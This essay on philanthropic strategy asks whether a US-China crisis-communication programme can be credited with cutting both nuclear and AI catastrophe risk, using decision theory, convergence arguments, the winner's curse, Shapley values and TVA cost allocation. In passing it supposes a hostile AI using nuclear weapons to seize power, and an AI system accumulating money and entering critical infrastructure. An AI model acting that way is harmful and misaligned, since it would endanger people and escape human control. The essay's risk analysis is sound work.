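A compromise can beat splitting the money when the specialist measures work against each other. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, a donor is torn between a theory on which more births are better and one on which fewer are better. Giving half the money to a fertility programme and half to contraception is worth 0 on both theories, because the effects cancel out. Spending it all on malaria nets is worth 3 on both, so the theories' representatives agree to do that.

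Nuclear and AI measures could conflict in a similar way. Giving AI systems a larger part in missile warning might prevent some false alarms but raise AI risk, and cutting a rival off from advanced chips might slow dangerous AI but make war more likely. If each specialist measure scored below −2 in the case it was not designed for, an even split between them would score less than 4, and the dual-risk measure would do better.

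Splitting the money also fails if the measures are indivisible. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooded mine with giraffes in one shaft and canaries in the other, where partly blocking both shafts would kill all the animals. If each specialist measure needed the full $10 million to achieve anything, half the money on each would buy nothing, and only the dual-risk measure would guarantee a positive score. But two donors with $10 million each could fund one specialist measure apiece and score 10 either way, while two dual-risk measures as good as the first would together score 8.

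The fairness argument is weaker for nuclear and AI risk than for people and animals. Preventing nuclear war and preventing AI catastrophe both fit within Coefficient Giving's global catastrophic risk worldview. If two people want to protect the same future but assign different probabilities to the risks, they disagree about facts, and they can average their probabilities without weighing values that can't be compared. Fairness matters more if one person cares mainly about people alive today and another about distant generations. A measure against survivable nuclear war could then appeal to both, whether or not it also reduced AI risk.

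Rethink Priorities has built tools to make such choices explicit. *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* presented early versions of two portfolio builders, one based on attitudes to risk and the other on a moral parliament. The model behind the Cross-Cause Fund scores charitable funds under 14 worldviews, combines the scores by six methods and takes a weighted average of the six budgets. It allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering each fund's cost-effectiveness as that fund receives money. *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports that more than $700,000 has been distributed according to the recommended split. Funds that don't address AI risk get less credit under worldviews that expect an AI catastrophe soon, much as nuclear measures do under the survival formula.

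This averaging still requires deciding which risk is larger. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can move significant parts of the budget. In reply to a question about the launch, it also agreed that results can be sensitive to giving any weight to effects more than 500 years away. Some of its 14 worldviews give those effects no weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't resolve it.

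### Deep uncertainty about models

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, developed robust decision making for cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities, how the system works or how to value the outcomes. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in thousands of possible futures, varying many assumptions at once. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, revise it and test it again. Decision-makers then see which weaknesses remain and what it would cost to remove them. Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best option in a given future, or by whether they reach an acceptable result in a wide range of futures.

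In the simple test, this method also favours the split, whose largest regret is 5 compared with 6 for the dual-risk measure. But analysts searching for failures may find a future that the original table left out, which gives the dual-risk measure its best chance of beating the split. Suppose an AI system's mistake could start a nuclear war that neither specialist measure would prevent, and the dual-risk measure would score 8 in that case. The split's worst score would then be 0, while the dual-risk measure's would still be 4. If the other two cases are equally likely, the dual-risk measure also has the highest expected score once the probability of the new case exceeds one in nine. Its supporters would then have to show that no affordable specialist measure covers the new case, since the donor could add one to the split.

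In the philosophical literature on cluelessness, Hilary Greaves and others argue that for many actions we have reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and no principled way to weigh them. Several sets of probabilities may fit the evidence equally well. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that in that case no set is better grounded than another, and that counting how many favour an action carries no information. Similarly, a plan that succeeds in 80% of the futures an analyst has chosen to simulate does not therefore have an 80% chance of success.

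Suppose the evidence is consistent with any probability from 20% to 80% that AI is the dominant risk. Each specialist measure then has an expected score between 2 and 8, while the split scores 5 and the dual-risk measure scores 4. A cautious rule prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at every probability in that range. Under this rule, the donor can prefer the split to the dual-risk measure but can't rank either specialist measure against any other option.

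Cluelessness can be worse when nobody knows whether an effect is good or bad. Crisis talks, for example, might calm a rivalry or give leaders the confidence to take greater risks. Rethink Priorities allows a different discount under each worldview for effects whose direction seems arbitrary, set separately for six periods from the next few years to more than 500 years ahead. The case for a dual-risk measure has to justify the direction of both its nuclear effect and its AI effect. If only the nuclear effect still counts after the discount, the donor should compare the measure with specialist nuclear measures on that effect alone.

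### When both effects rest on one assumption

A measure that reduces two risks doesn't provide diversification if both effects depend on the same thing going right. The crisis-communication programme works only if officials in Washington and Beijing answer the telephone and believe what they hear. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this kind of diplomacy works. The programme's reductions of 0.2 points in nuclear risk and 0.1 points in AI risk are then averages over two outcomes. If diplomacy works, the reductions are 0.4 and 0.2 points, and if it fails, both are zero.

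Two specialist measures could together cost the same as this one and have the same average effects. One might improve the sensors that detect missile launches, and the other might develop better ways of monitoring AI systems. Each would also have a 50% chance of working, but independently of the other.

| Result | Programme | Two independent specialist measures |
|---|---|---|
| Both risks fall | 50% | 25% |
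| Only nuclear risk falls | 0% | 25% |
| Only AI risk falls | 0% | 25% |
| Neither risk falls | 50% | 25% |
| Average sum of the reductions | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

Someone who maximises expected value will be almost indifferent between these options, but a donor who chose the programme as a hedge has twice the chance of achieving nothing. The steady 4 in the original test could hide the same problem. If it is the average of 8 when diplomacy works and 0 when it fails, the dual-risk measure's true worst case is 0.

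Investors have overestimated how diversified they were, even with much better data. *The Risk Allocation Framework* (2013), by the investment consultancy Cambridge Associates, describes how institutions added new kinds of assets to their portfolios and found that several carried the same underlying risks. Shares in natural-resource companies and the debts of troubled firms, for example, both exposed them to the stock market. Philanthropic grants can also share a risk because they rest on the same reasoning. Karnofsky conceded that Open Philanthropy's bets shared some reasoning, which limited how much it could learn from having several of them. Rethink Priorities notes that in policy work one organisation's blunder can damage the prospects of others, and thinks this may matter most for AI grants.

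Splitting the budget between nuclear and AI projects doesn't guarantee independent outcomes either. A nuclear arms-control treaty and an AI treaty between the same two governments could both collapse in one crisis over Taiwan. If the donor already pays for several diplomatic projects, adding the crisis-communication programme makes the portfolio more dependent on diplomacy, and a technical measure against just one of the risks might diversify it more.

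## The case for suspicion when one measure is said to help two causes

People who already support a measure have a reason to find a second benefit, whether or not it exists. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver arguing that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare, Oliver says he thinks the opera is best for that too. His second claim is surprising because the best option for one purpose is usually not the best for another. It is suspicious because his enthusiasm for opera explains it better than an impartial search for ways to improve welfare would.

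Lewis pictures the options as points on a chart, with one axis for how well they serve each purpose. If the points lie on a straight line, which Lewis calls strong convergence, the best option for one purpose must also be the best for the other. Under weak convergence, which is more common, the points form a tilted ellipse, and options that do well on one axis tend to do fairly well on the other. But because the end of an ellipse is rounded, its highest point and its rightmost point are usually different options.

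One reason for suspicion is that people who push hard for one goal often sacrifice the other. Fit people tend to run and throw well, but elite sprinters and elite discus throwers train differently. Chance produces different winners even without such trade-offs. In *Why the tails come apart* (2014), Lewis imagines a world where wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. The few most intelligent people will probably be about average in conscientiousness. Far more people are slightly less intelligent, and a few of them will also be exceptionally conscientious, so the richest person probably comes from this larger group.

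### The best of 1,000 measures

Suppose funders can choose among 1,000 measures whose effects on each risk follow a normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a statistical essay by the writer Gwern, compares ways to calculate how far above the mean the best of a group is expected to lie. For 1,000 measures, the answer is about 3.24 standard deviations.

The best nuclear measure's expected AI score is its nuclear score, 3.24, multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 0 if the sets are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected AI score is about 0.97, near the 83rd percentile. About 170 of the 1,000 measures would therefore reduce AI risk more, and the best of them would score 3.24.

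| Claim about the best nuclear measure | Chance if scores are unrelated | Chance at correlation 0.3 | Chance at correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average on AI risk | 50% | 84% | Over 99% |
| In the top 10% on AI risk | 10% | 37% | 90% |
| In the top 1% on AI risk | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| The best on AI risk | 0.1% | About 1% | About 12% |

Supporters who claim that the best measure for reducing nuclear risk is also the best for reducing AI risk are probably wrong, even if measures' effects on the two risks have a correlation of 0.7. The best nuclear measure probably does better than average on AI risk, but the average measure may do nothing about AI. The correlation is likely to be higher when the two risks share more causes.

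The more options there are, the less likely it is that one is best on both counts. In Gwern's simulations, the same candidate has an even chance of topping both lists at a correlation of 0.78 if there are 10 candidates, but with 100 candidates the correlation must be 0.91. A donor choosing between two proposals shouldn't be surprised if one is better on both counts, since that happens two times in three at a correlation of 0.5.

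Lewis adds, crediting Cotton-Barratt, that convergence is more likely when a few options far outperform the rest. This applies only if the same quality makes those options outstanding for both causes. If a measure is a hundred times better than its rivals at reducing nuclear risk, for reasons unrelated to AI, it is no more likely to be the best at reducing AI risk than a measure that barely beats its rivals on nuclear risk.

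### How noisy estimates inflate the benefit

Donors choose measures by their estimated value because nobody can see the true value. A measure can rank first because it is good or because somebody overestimated it, and usually both contribute. The top estimate therefore tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. This upward bias is usually called the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives three ways to measure it. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), researchers first noticed it in auctions and then in managers' decisions, where they called it "post-decision surprise" or the "optimizer's curse".

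*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the best, gives a formula for the size of the bias. In its simplest form:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

Here *h*² is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences, *σ* is the standard deviation of the estimates, and *κ* is the number of standard deviations by which the best estimate is expected to exceed the mean, which is 3.24 for 1,000 measures. If half the variation in the nuclear estimates is error, the measure with the best estimate will appear to lie 4.6 standard deviations of the true values above the mean but will really lie about 2.3 above it. Its expected AI score falls from 0.97 to 0.69, near the 75th percentile.

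The second benefit can also result from selection. Suppose a nuclear organisation estimates its measure's effect on four other risks: AI, pandemics, climate change and cyberattacks. Suppose also that the true effect on each is zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. On average, the most favourable of the four estimates will be a reduction of about 0.1 points. If that estimate is the one for AI, the organisation can report an AI benefit as large as the one in the running example, even though every calculation was honest.

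Selective reporting can even make a harmful measure look beneficial. Suppose a measure really raises AI risk by 0.1 points, and estimates again have a standard error of 0.1. About one estimate in six will show a fall in risk. If supporters mention AI only when the estimate is favourable, the same paper's result for a single harmful candidate implies that the falls they report will average about 0.05 points.

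Testing the chosen measure on fresh data normally exposes an estimate that was high by luck, but it can't correct a faulty model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an artificial case in which a model predicts past outcomes accurately, past treatments were assigned at random, and analysts check their results on separate data. The treatment they choose still achieves nothing, despite its estimated benefit, because it is of a kind that was rare in the data, where the model's errors are large. Estimates of how a hotline would affect an AI catastrophe have even less support, because there are no past cases.

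### Nuclear work with an AI label

The other part of Lewis's argument is about motives. Lewis describes people who become convinced that the far future matters most, yet keep recommending the same poverty or animal charities for new reasons. They point to some benefit for the far future and say that direct work on it is speculative, but they seldom show that this benefit is any less speculative. They also don't usually ask whether another indirect route would be better, or whether their new goal should change which poverty or animal projects they support.

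Aird (2022), in *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, applied this warning to nuclear work that people justify by its benefits for other causes, typically AI. Such work might train future AI policy specialists, build credibility with security officials or draw lessons from arms control. Two people told Aird that their organisations saw such indirect benefits as a major argument for working on nuclear risk. Aird thought the benefits were important but worried that people already interested in nuclear weapons would overestimate them and, even more, that they would overlook alternatives. For example, someone who wants to train AI policy specialists could start them on cybersecurity or on less dangerous AI problems. Aird called this a tentative concern and knew that some people had considered those alternatives.

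If a project is meant to reduce AI risk, that purpose should change the work. Aird suggests that historians who study nuclear treaties mainly to inform AI policy should write with that aim in mind, and that funders might treat grants for this work as AI grants. Similarly, if the worry is that a hostile AI system might use nuclear weapons to seize power, persuading leaders not to launch would do little to help, but changing arsenals so that nobody could detonate many weapons might. A funder who adopts an AI rationale but keeps funding exactly the same projects has probably added the rationale to a decision already made.

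Crisis communication has a similar history. The United States and China set up a hotline in 1998 and a military telephone link in 2008, and the AI rationale came later. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed either a new line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. The order of events proves little, since few people in 1998 were worried about AI incidents. The lack of a careful estimate of the AI benefit is a bigger problem. Ruhl describes two situations in which a call might help. In one, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. In the other, an AI system in a third country starts accumulating money and trying to enter critical infrastructure. Ruhl doesn't estimate how likely either is or how often a call would prevent a disaster, and notes that China has ignored calls in past crises.

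Ruhl also manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks and discloses that the fund paid for a study of a related proposal. This doesn't justify dismissing the argument, and a short policy article doesn't have to include a risk model. But the article gives a donor no basis for entering 0.1 points in the AI column.

A donor can get better evidence from people who started with the AI problem. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* considers what officials would need if, for instance, thieves stole and spread the weights of an advanced model. It recommends a dedicated channel because existing ones fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings modelled on the two countries' talks about military encounters at sea. These proposals make it more believable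 that communication can reduce AI risk. They also suggest that a line designed for nuclear crises would provide only part of the benefit without changes such as putting AI specialists at both ends.

### When one measure is still the best choice

A donor who cares about both risks doesn't need a measure that is best on each. With 1,000 measures, a correlation of 0.3 and equal weight on both scores, the measure with the highest total will score about 2.6 on each risk, or 5.2 in total. About five measures will beat it on nuclear risk and about five on AI. The best nuclear measure will total only about 4.2, as will a budget split between the best nuclear measure and the best AI measure. The donor therefore has to search for the highest total, rather than take the best nuclear measure and add up its side effects. The advantage of the highest-total measure shrinks if a few measures are many times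 better than the rest, because one outstanding effect can then determine the total.

Replacing coal with gas in power stations is an example from the debate over Lewis's essay. On a rough comparison, the switch cuts air pollution by about 93% but carbon emissions by only about 50%. A campaigner who cared only about air quality could be nearly satisfied with gas, while one who cared only about the climate would want a replacement that emits no carbon. The two benefits tend to go together, but they favour different choices. Someone who wants to prevent deaths from either cause should add the two effects, and might end up choosing a measure that is best for neither.

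A comment on the essay goes further, comparing Lewis's warning to the Tinbergen rule in economics, by which a government needs at least as many policy instruments as it has independent targets. On this view, aid agencies should concentrate on poverty, even if that means paying for gas power plants, and other money should go to the most effective climate projects. But the comment also cites a randomised trial in which paying Ugandan farmers to conserve their forests prevented emissions at $0.46 per ton of carbon dioxide, compared with an average of $13 for preventing deforestation in Brazil. The cheaper option also gave cash to farmers in a poor country. One trial may not predict the results of a large programme, and the payments may be far from the best way to reduce poverty, but a second benefit doesn't always reduce the first.

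Another commenter argued that most of the options that are very good for one purpose may also be very good for another, even if the best option differs. Lewis accepted that this makes convergence less surprising, but still found it odd for one small group of options to rank highest for three or four purposes. A claim that a measure reduces two risks is easier to believe than a claim that it also prevents pandemics and slows climate change.

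A proxy can also be the better guide if direct estimates are bad enough, as Lewis concedes in a note. If direct estimates of the 1,000 measures' effects on AI risk have a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth, the measure with the best direct estimate will have a true AI score of about 0.65, lower than the 0.97 expected of the best nuclear measure. Some critics of the essay argue similarly for proven charities, on the grounds that every estimate of long-term effects is speculative. But nuclear estimates are unreliable too. If half their variation is error, choosing by them yields an AI score of 0.69, only slightly better than direct estimation.

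### Discounting the AI effect

As Lewis says, Oliver could be "biased and right". He may also be one-sided for an innocent reason: the person then running Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity, commented that conference organisers often ask specialists to make the strongest case for their own field. Eleanor should give Oliver's endorsement less weight, but she still has to consider his arguments.

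Suppose a donor starts with a 25% credence that the programme's AI effect is real. An independent analyst would endorse the effect 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so the analyst's endorsement should raise the donor's credence to 57%. A committed supporter would endorse it in either case, so the supporter's endorsement should leave the credence at 25%. Lowering it would mean treating the supporter's enthusiasm as evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

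The programme raises total survival probability by 0.278 points if the AI effect is real, and by 0.18 points, from the nuclear effect alone, if it isn't. With a 25% chance that the AI effect is real, the expected gain is 0.25 × 0.278 + 0.75 × 0.18, or about 0.20 points.

| Chance that the AI effect is real | Expected gain in survival | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.278 points | $36 million |
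| 50% | 0.229 points | $44 million |
| 25% | 0.205 points | $49 million |
| 0% | 0.180 points | $56 million |

The specialist nuclear measure raises survival by 0.225 points for the same $10 million, so the programme is the better buy only if the chance that its AI effect is real exceeds about 46%. At 25%, the donor should choose the specialist measure, even though the programme's second benefit still adds some value. If there is also a 10% chance that the programme raises AI risk by 0.1 points, its expected gain falls a little further, to about 0.195 points.

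This calculation assumes that the nuclear effects are certain, which favours the specialist measure. Suppose instead that each measure's nuclear effect has a 50% chance of being real, and the programme's AI effect still has a 25% chance. The programme's expected gain is then about 0.115 points and the specialist measure's is 0.113, so the programme is narrowly ahead again. A donor who discounts the AI effect as unverified should also ask how well anyone has verified the nuclear effects, including the 0.25 points claimed for the specialist measure.

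## The case for dividing credit with the Shapley value

Once evaluators have settled what a measure is worth, the people behind it may still disagree about how much of that value each can claim. Suppose a project worth 100 can go ahead only if two funders both give grants. Each funder has a counterfactual impact of 100, so their claims add up to 200.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit so that the shares add up to the total value. Each participant's share is the value they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. The funder who joins first adds nothing, because the project still lacks half its money, and the funder who joins second adds 100. Each funder is second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

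For *n* participants, *Coalitional Game Theory in Power Systems* (2023) gives the formula:

share of *i* = sum, over every group *S* that includes *i*, of [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the value that group *S* could produce by itself, and *s* is the number of members in *S*. The factorial factor is the fraction of joining orders in which *i* joins after all the other members of *S* and before everyone else. With two funders, the formula gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50.

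Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties, which Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, list in terms of costs:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Only contributions matter, so two participants who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the same people take part in two separate projects, each person's share of the combined result is the sum of their shares in the two.

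If two foundations each pay half the cost of the crisis-communication programme, and neither half is any use alone, each gets credit for 0.139 of the 0.278 points by which the programme raises survival. The rule also works for measures that overlap. In the earlier example, the hotline and the requirement for human involvement would each cut nuclear risk by 0.2 points alone, but together they would cut it by only 0.3 points. Each adds 0.1 points once the other is in place, so crediting them with only those additions would account for 0.2 of the 0.3 points. The Shapley value gives each measure 0.15 points, which accounts for the full reduction.

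### Sempere's argument

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues in an online essay, *Shapley values*, that people who work together should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 if they choose the joint project and 10 if they choose separate ones, so maximising counterfactual impact favours the joint project, even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. Maximising Shapley value favours the separate projects, because each person's Shapley value is 10 for those and 7.5 for the joint project.

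Counterfactual claims can also add up to too little. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero and neither gets credit. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

Sempere also offers an informal proof that if everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar, they maximise the total good done, but this claim is too strong. If the joint project were worth 30, Alice's Shapley value from it would be 15 and she would prefer it to her own project. But if Bob funded his own project anyway, her $1,000 would achieve nothing, so she still has to know what Bob will do.

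### What the critics replied

Some commenters on the essay replied that counterfactual impact is fine as long as nobody adds it up across people. Two parents can each truthfully claim that their child would not exist without them, but adding their claims together would count the child twice. Counterfactual reasoning can also solve Alice and Bob's problem if they decide as a pair. Together they can produce 15 or 20, so they should choose 20.

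Another commenter considered what Alice should do if Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project. She can complete it, producing 15, or fund her own project, producing 10. If she compares her Shapley values of 7.5 and 10, she will fund her own project and leave the world worse off. A defender of the Shapley value answered that this misapplies it, because Bob's payment is now a fixed fact. Alice is the only participant left, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact, 15. The defender seems right, but concedes the main point that a decision depends on what one's own action changes, given what others have done or will do.

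It isn't always clear which choices are fixed. One reply noted that large funders deal with each other year after year and adjust their grants to what the others give. A foundation that treats its partner's money as certain this year may find that the partner gives less next year. For a one-off grant to a programme that already has half its money, counterfactual impact is the better guide. Two foundations planning several years of joint work should first agree on a plan that maximises their combined effect, and may then use Shapley values to divide the credit.

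| Question about the project worth 100 | Measure to use | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the second funder's grant change, once the first has paid? | Counterfactual impact of one funder | 100 |
| What do the two grants change together? | Counterfactual impact of the pair | 100 |
| How much can each funder report, if the reports must add up? | Shapley value | 50 |

One commenter recommended counterfactuals for making decisions and Shapley values for "bragging rights". Shapley values are a little more useful than that, because people who expect a fair share of the credit may be more willing to cooperate. But the 50 in the table doesn't help a funder decide whether to make the second grant.

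### Who counts as a participant

Shapley values also depend on how an evaluator groups the participants, which is a more serious problem for comparing charities. In an example from Sempere's essay, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for half of the extra 500,000, at a cost of $0.40 per vaccination. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for only an eleventh, and its cost rises to $2.20. The charity's counterfactual cost per vaccination is $0.20 under both groupings.

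The crisis-communication programme has the same problem. Each foundation pays $5 million and gets credit for 0.139 points, or $36 million per point of survival. But the programme also needs the cooperation of the US and Chinese governments. If they count as two more necessary participants, each foundation's share halves and its cost doubles to $72 million per point. The specialist nuclear measure costs about $44 million per point if a single donor gets all the credit, so counting the governments reverses the ranking without any change to either measure. A fair comparison would also have to count the governments, contractors and researchers behind the specialist measure, and there is no obvious rule for whom to leave out. Sempere acknowledges that it is difficult to compare fields where a project needs four participants with fields where it needs a hundred.

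### Dividing a shared cost

The Shapley value can divide costs as well as credit. Suppose the crisis-communication programme costs $10 million, a version for nuclear crises alone would cost $8 million, and a version for AI incidents alone would cost $6 million. Sharing equipment, translators and meetings therefore saves $4 million compared with building two separate programmes.

| Order of joining | Nuclear budget pays | AI budget pays |
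|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first | $8 million | $2 million |
| AI first | $4 million | $6 million |
| Average (Shapley shares) | $6 million | $4 million |

Each budget pays $2 million less than its own version would cost. Tijs and Driessen note that several other methods from game theory give the same answer when there are two parties.

A nuclear foundation that had already decided to build its $8 million version might instead charge the AI budget only the extra $2 million. The AI funder would gladly accept, since it would get the whole $4 million saving, while the nuclear foundation would still pay the $8 million it had planned to spend. But the foundation could equally argue that the AI part came first and that it owed only the extra $4 million for the nuclear part. If both funders recorded only their extra costs, they would enter $2 million and $4 million, leaving out $4 million of the programme's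 cost. Adding extra costs therefore understates the total cost, much as adding two counterfactual claims overstates the total benefit.

### The dams of the Tennessee Valley

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop the Tennessee River, where the same dam could deepen the channel for ships, hold back floods and generate electricity. The founding law, now part of *Title 16—Conservation* in the US Code, required the TVA's board to divide the cost of its dams among flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defence and power. From 1935 the law also set the aim of selling surplus power for more than it cost to produce, so assigning more of a dam's cost to power meant that electricity customers had to provide more revenue.

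The TVA had made seven such divisions by the time the Federal Power Commission reviewed its figures in 1949, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a chapter of a later government report. The last covered 16 projects that had cost $562.8 million by June 1945. About $217.1 million of this was for things that served a single purpose, and the other $345.6 million was joint costs.

The TVA considered 13 methods of dividing the joint costs, including an equal split. For the one it chose, engineers estimated the cost of getting the same navigation, flood control and power from three separate systems, and checked that each system would be worth building. They subtracted the direct cost of each purpose from the cost of its separate system, and divided the joint costs roughly in proportion to what remained.

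| $ million | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a separate system | 225.5 | 227.7 | 374.9 |
| Direct costs | 41.3 | 47.3 | 128.6 |
| Remainder | 184.3 | 180.4 | 246.3 |
| Share of joint costs | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Total charged | 145.0 | 151.0 | 266.9 |

Each purpose's share of the cost was far less than a separate system for it would have cost. The TVA described all such divisions as informed judgement. Its chief engineer, Parker (1943), argued in *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* that the choice of method mattered little, because for the first three dams even a large change in how the TVA divided the joint costs had a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total. His argument is weaker for the later division covering all 16 projects, where joint costs made up 61% of the total. Moving a tenth of those joint costs from one purpose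 to another would have shifted about $35 million.

Forecasts of benefits could matter even more. In an early study, the TVA forecast that shippers would save $10 million a year by using the river, but by 1945 it had cut its forecast to about $3.5 million. At an interest rate of 5%, the lower figure would justify spending about $69 million on navigation, not $225.5 million. If these savings were the only benefit of navigation, its share of the joint costs should have been about 6% instead of 30%. The Army Corps of Engineers' 1948 forecast of $8.1 million a year would make the share about 22%. These forecasters could survey shippers and count tons of freight, while anyone dividing a measure's cost according to how much it reduces AI risk has much less evidence to use.

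### Separable costs and the link to game theory

Water engineers later favoured a variant called the separable costs–remaining benefits method. A purpose's separable cost is the amount by which the whole project would become cheaper without it. This can include part of a shared structure, such as the extra height a dam needs to hold floodwater. Engineers first charge each purpose its separable cost. To divide the remaining cost, they take each purpose's benefit or the cost of a separate project for it, whichever is lower, and subtract its separable cost. Each purpose's share is proportional to the result. The Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet *EP 1165-2-1* records that federal agencies accepted this method in 1954, along with the TVA's and a third based on use of the facilities.

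In the crisis-communication example, the separable cost is $4 million for the nuclear part and $2 million for the AI part, which leaves $4 million to divide. If both benefits are large, it would be worth paying up to $4 million more from either budget. Each budget therefore pays $2 million more, which brings the totals to $6 million for nuclear and $4 million for AI, the same as the Shapley shares.

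In a 1942 study of the TVA, Joseph Ransmeier proposed that no purpose or group of purposes should be charged more than it would cost to serve separately. A purpose charged more would be subsidising the others, and if it had its own funder, that funder would have a reason to leave. Game theorists later called the set of cost divisions that meet Ransmeier's condition the core.

In *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority*, Heaney and Straffin (1981) found that one of the methods the TVA considered always gives the same result as a solution the economist Dermot Gately published in 1974. Staudacher and Anwander (2019) explain this result in *Conditions for the uniqueness of the Gately point for cooperative games*. The TVA method works like the separable-costs method but assumes that every purpose is worth at least the cost of serving it separately. Gately was studying how regions of India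 could share the gains from a joint electricity grid. For each participant, he divided what the others would lose if that participant left by what the participant would lose. A participant with a high ratio has a strong threat, because they would lose much less by leaving than the others would. Gately's solution makes the ratio equal for everyone. With $6 million and $4 million shares, the ratio is 1 for both budgets, because if either withdrew, each would lose $2 million.

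With three participants, as in the TVA's division among navigation, flood control and power, Gately's solution lies in the core whenever the core isn't empty, a result that *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (2025) attributes to Gilles and Mallozzi. With more participants, Gately's solution and the Shapley value can both fall outside the core. In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) tested seven methods on a water system for 18 Swedish municipalities. They combined the municipalities into six groups to avoid estimating costs for 262,143 combinations, and warned that the grouping could affect the result. Three of the groups could together have supplied themselves for 27.26 million kronor. The Shapley value charged them 27.69 million and the separable-costs method 29.80 million, so under either method they would have paid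 less by supplying themselves.

The separable-costs method also lowered one group's bill by 160,000 kronor when Young and colleagues added a cost overrun of 4 million. They concluded that no method is best in every case, but that this one may be among the worst by the standards of fairness they considered. Most of these problems arise when three or more parties share a cost, so a nuclear funder and an AI funder dividing one bill would avoid them.

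### One donor or two budgets

A donor who values both risk reductions can ignore all these methods and compare the options by total cost and total effect. The nuclear-only version would raise survival by 0.18 points for $8 million, or $44 million per point. The joint programme raises it by 0.278 points for $10 million, or $36 million per point. Dividing the cost between the two effects can lead to a worse decision.

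| Cost charged to AI | Cost charged to nuclear | AI cost per point of survival | Nuclear cost per point of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (extra cost) | $8 million | $20 million | $44 million |
| $4 million (Shapley share) | $6 million | $41 million | $33 million |
| $6 million (separate cost) | $4 million | $61 million | $22 million |

Suppose the donor can buy survival elsewhere for $40 million per point. On the Shapley shares, the AI part looks too expensive at $41 million per point, while the nuclear part looks well worth funding. But dropping the AI part would save only $2 million, not $4 million, and the remaining nuclear programme would cost $44 million per point, too much to be worth funding. To decide whether to include AI, the donor should compare its benefit with the extra $2 million it costs.

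Costs do need to be divided between separate budgets, whether these belong to two foundations or to one organisation whose donors have restricted what each fund can pay for. A workable division depends on the benefits as well as the costs. Suppose the nuclear funder values its part at $9 million and the AI funder values its part at only $2.5 million. The joint programme is worth $1.5 million more than it costs, compared with $1 million for the nuclear-only version, so it is the best choice overall. But the AI funder would refuse to pay its Shapley share of $4 million for something it values at $2.5 million, so the nuclear funder would build its own version instead.

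Any AI contribution between $2 million and $2.5 million would leave both funders better off than if the nuclear funder acted alone. The separable-costs method gives about $2.44 million, because it accounts for what the AI funder is willing to pay. The Shapley value also gives a contribution in this range if the funders use it to divide the net benefit instead of the cost. Cooperation adds $0.5 million to what the nuclear funder could gain alone. Each funder gets half of that increase, so the AI funder pays $2.25 million.

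## Whether nuclear war and AI catastrophe can be put on one scale of loss

An evaluator has to calculate a programme's total value before dividing the credit for it. The crisis-communication programme's total of 0.278 points of survival is based on treating nuclear and AI catastrophes as equal losses, each ending humanity's long-term future, but most nuclear wars probably wouldn't end it. If the two catastrophes differ in severity, the programme's value depends on how the evaluator measures loss.

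An evaluator could count the expected deaths of people alive now. Standard cost-benefit analysis instead measures what citizens would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. People most concerned about future generations estimate the expected loss of humanity's long-run future, so they give very little weight to a war from which humanity recovers.

Suppose a nuclear catastrophe would kill 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people, including half of the 330 million Americans, and destroy the long-run future in 2% of cases. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. The table values the programme's two effects on each scale, and the willingness-to-pay scale uses $7 million per American life.

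| Scale of loss | Nuclear risk cut by 0.2 points | AI risk cut by 0.1 points | Nuclear share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths worldwide | 4 million lives | 8 million lives | 33% |
| Americans' willingness to pay | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 50% |
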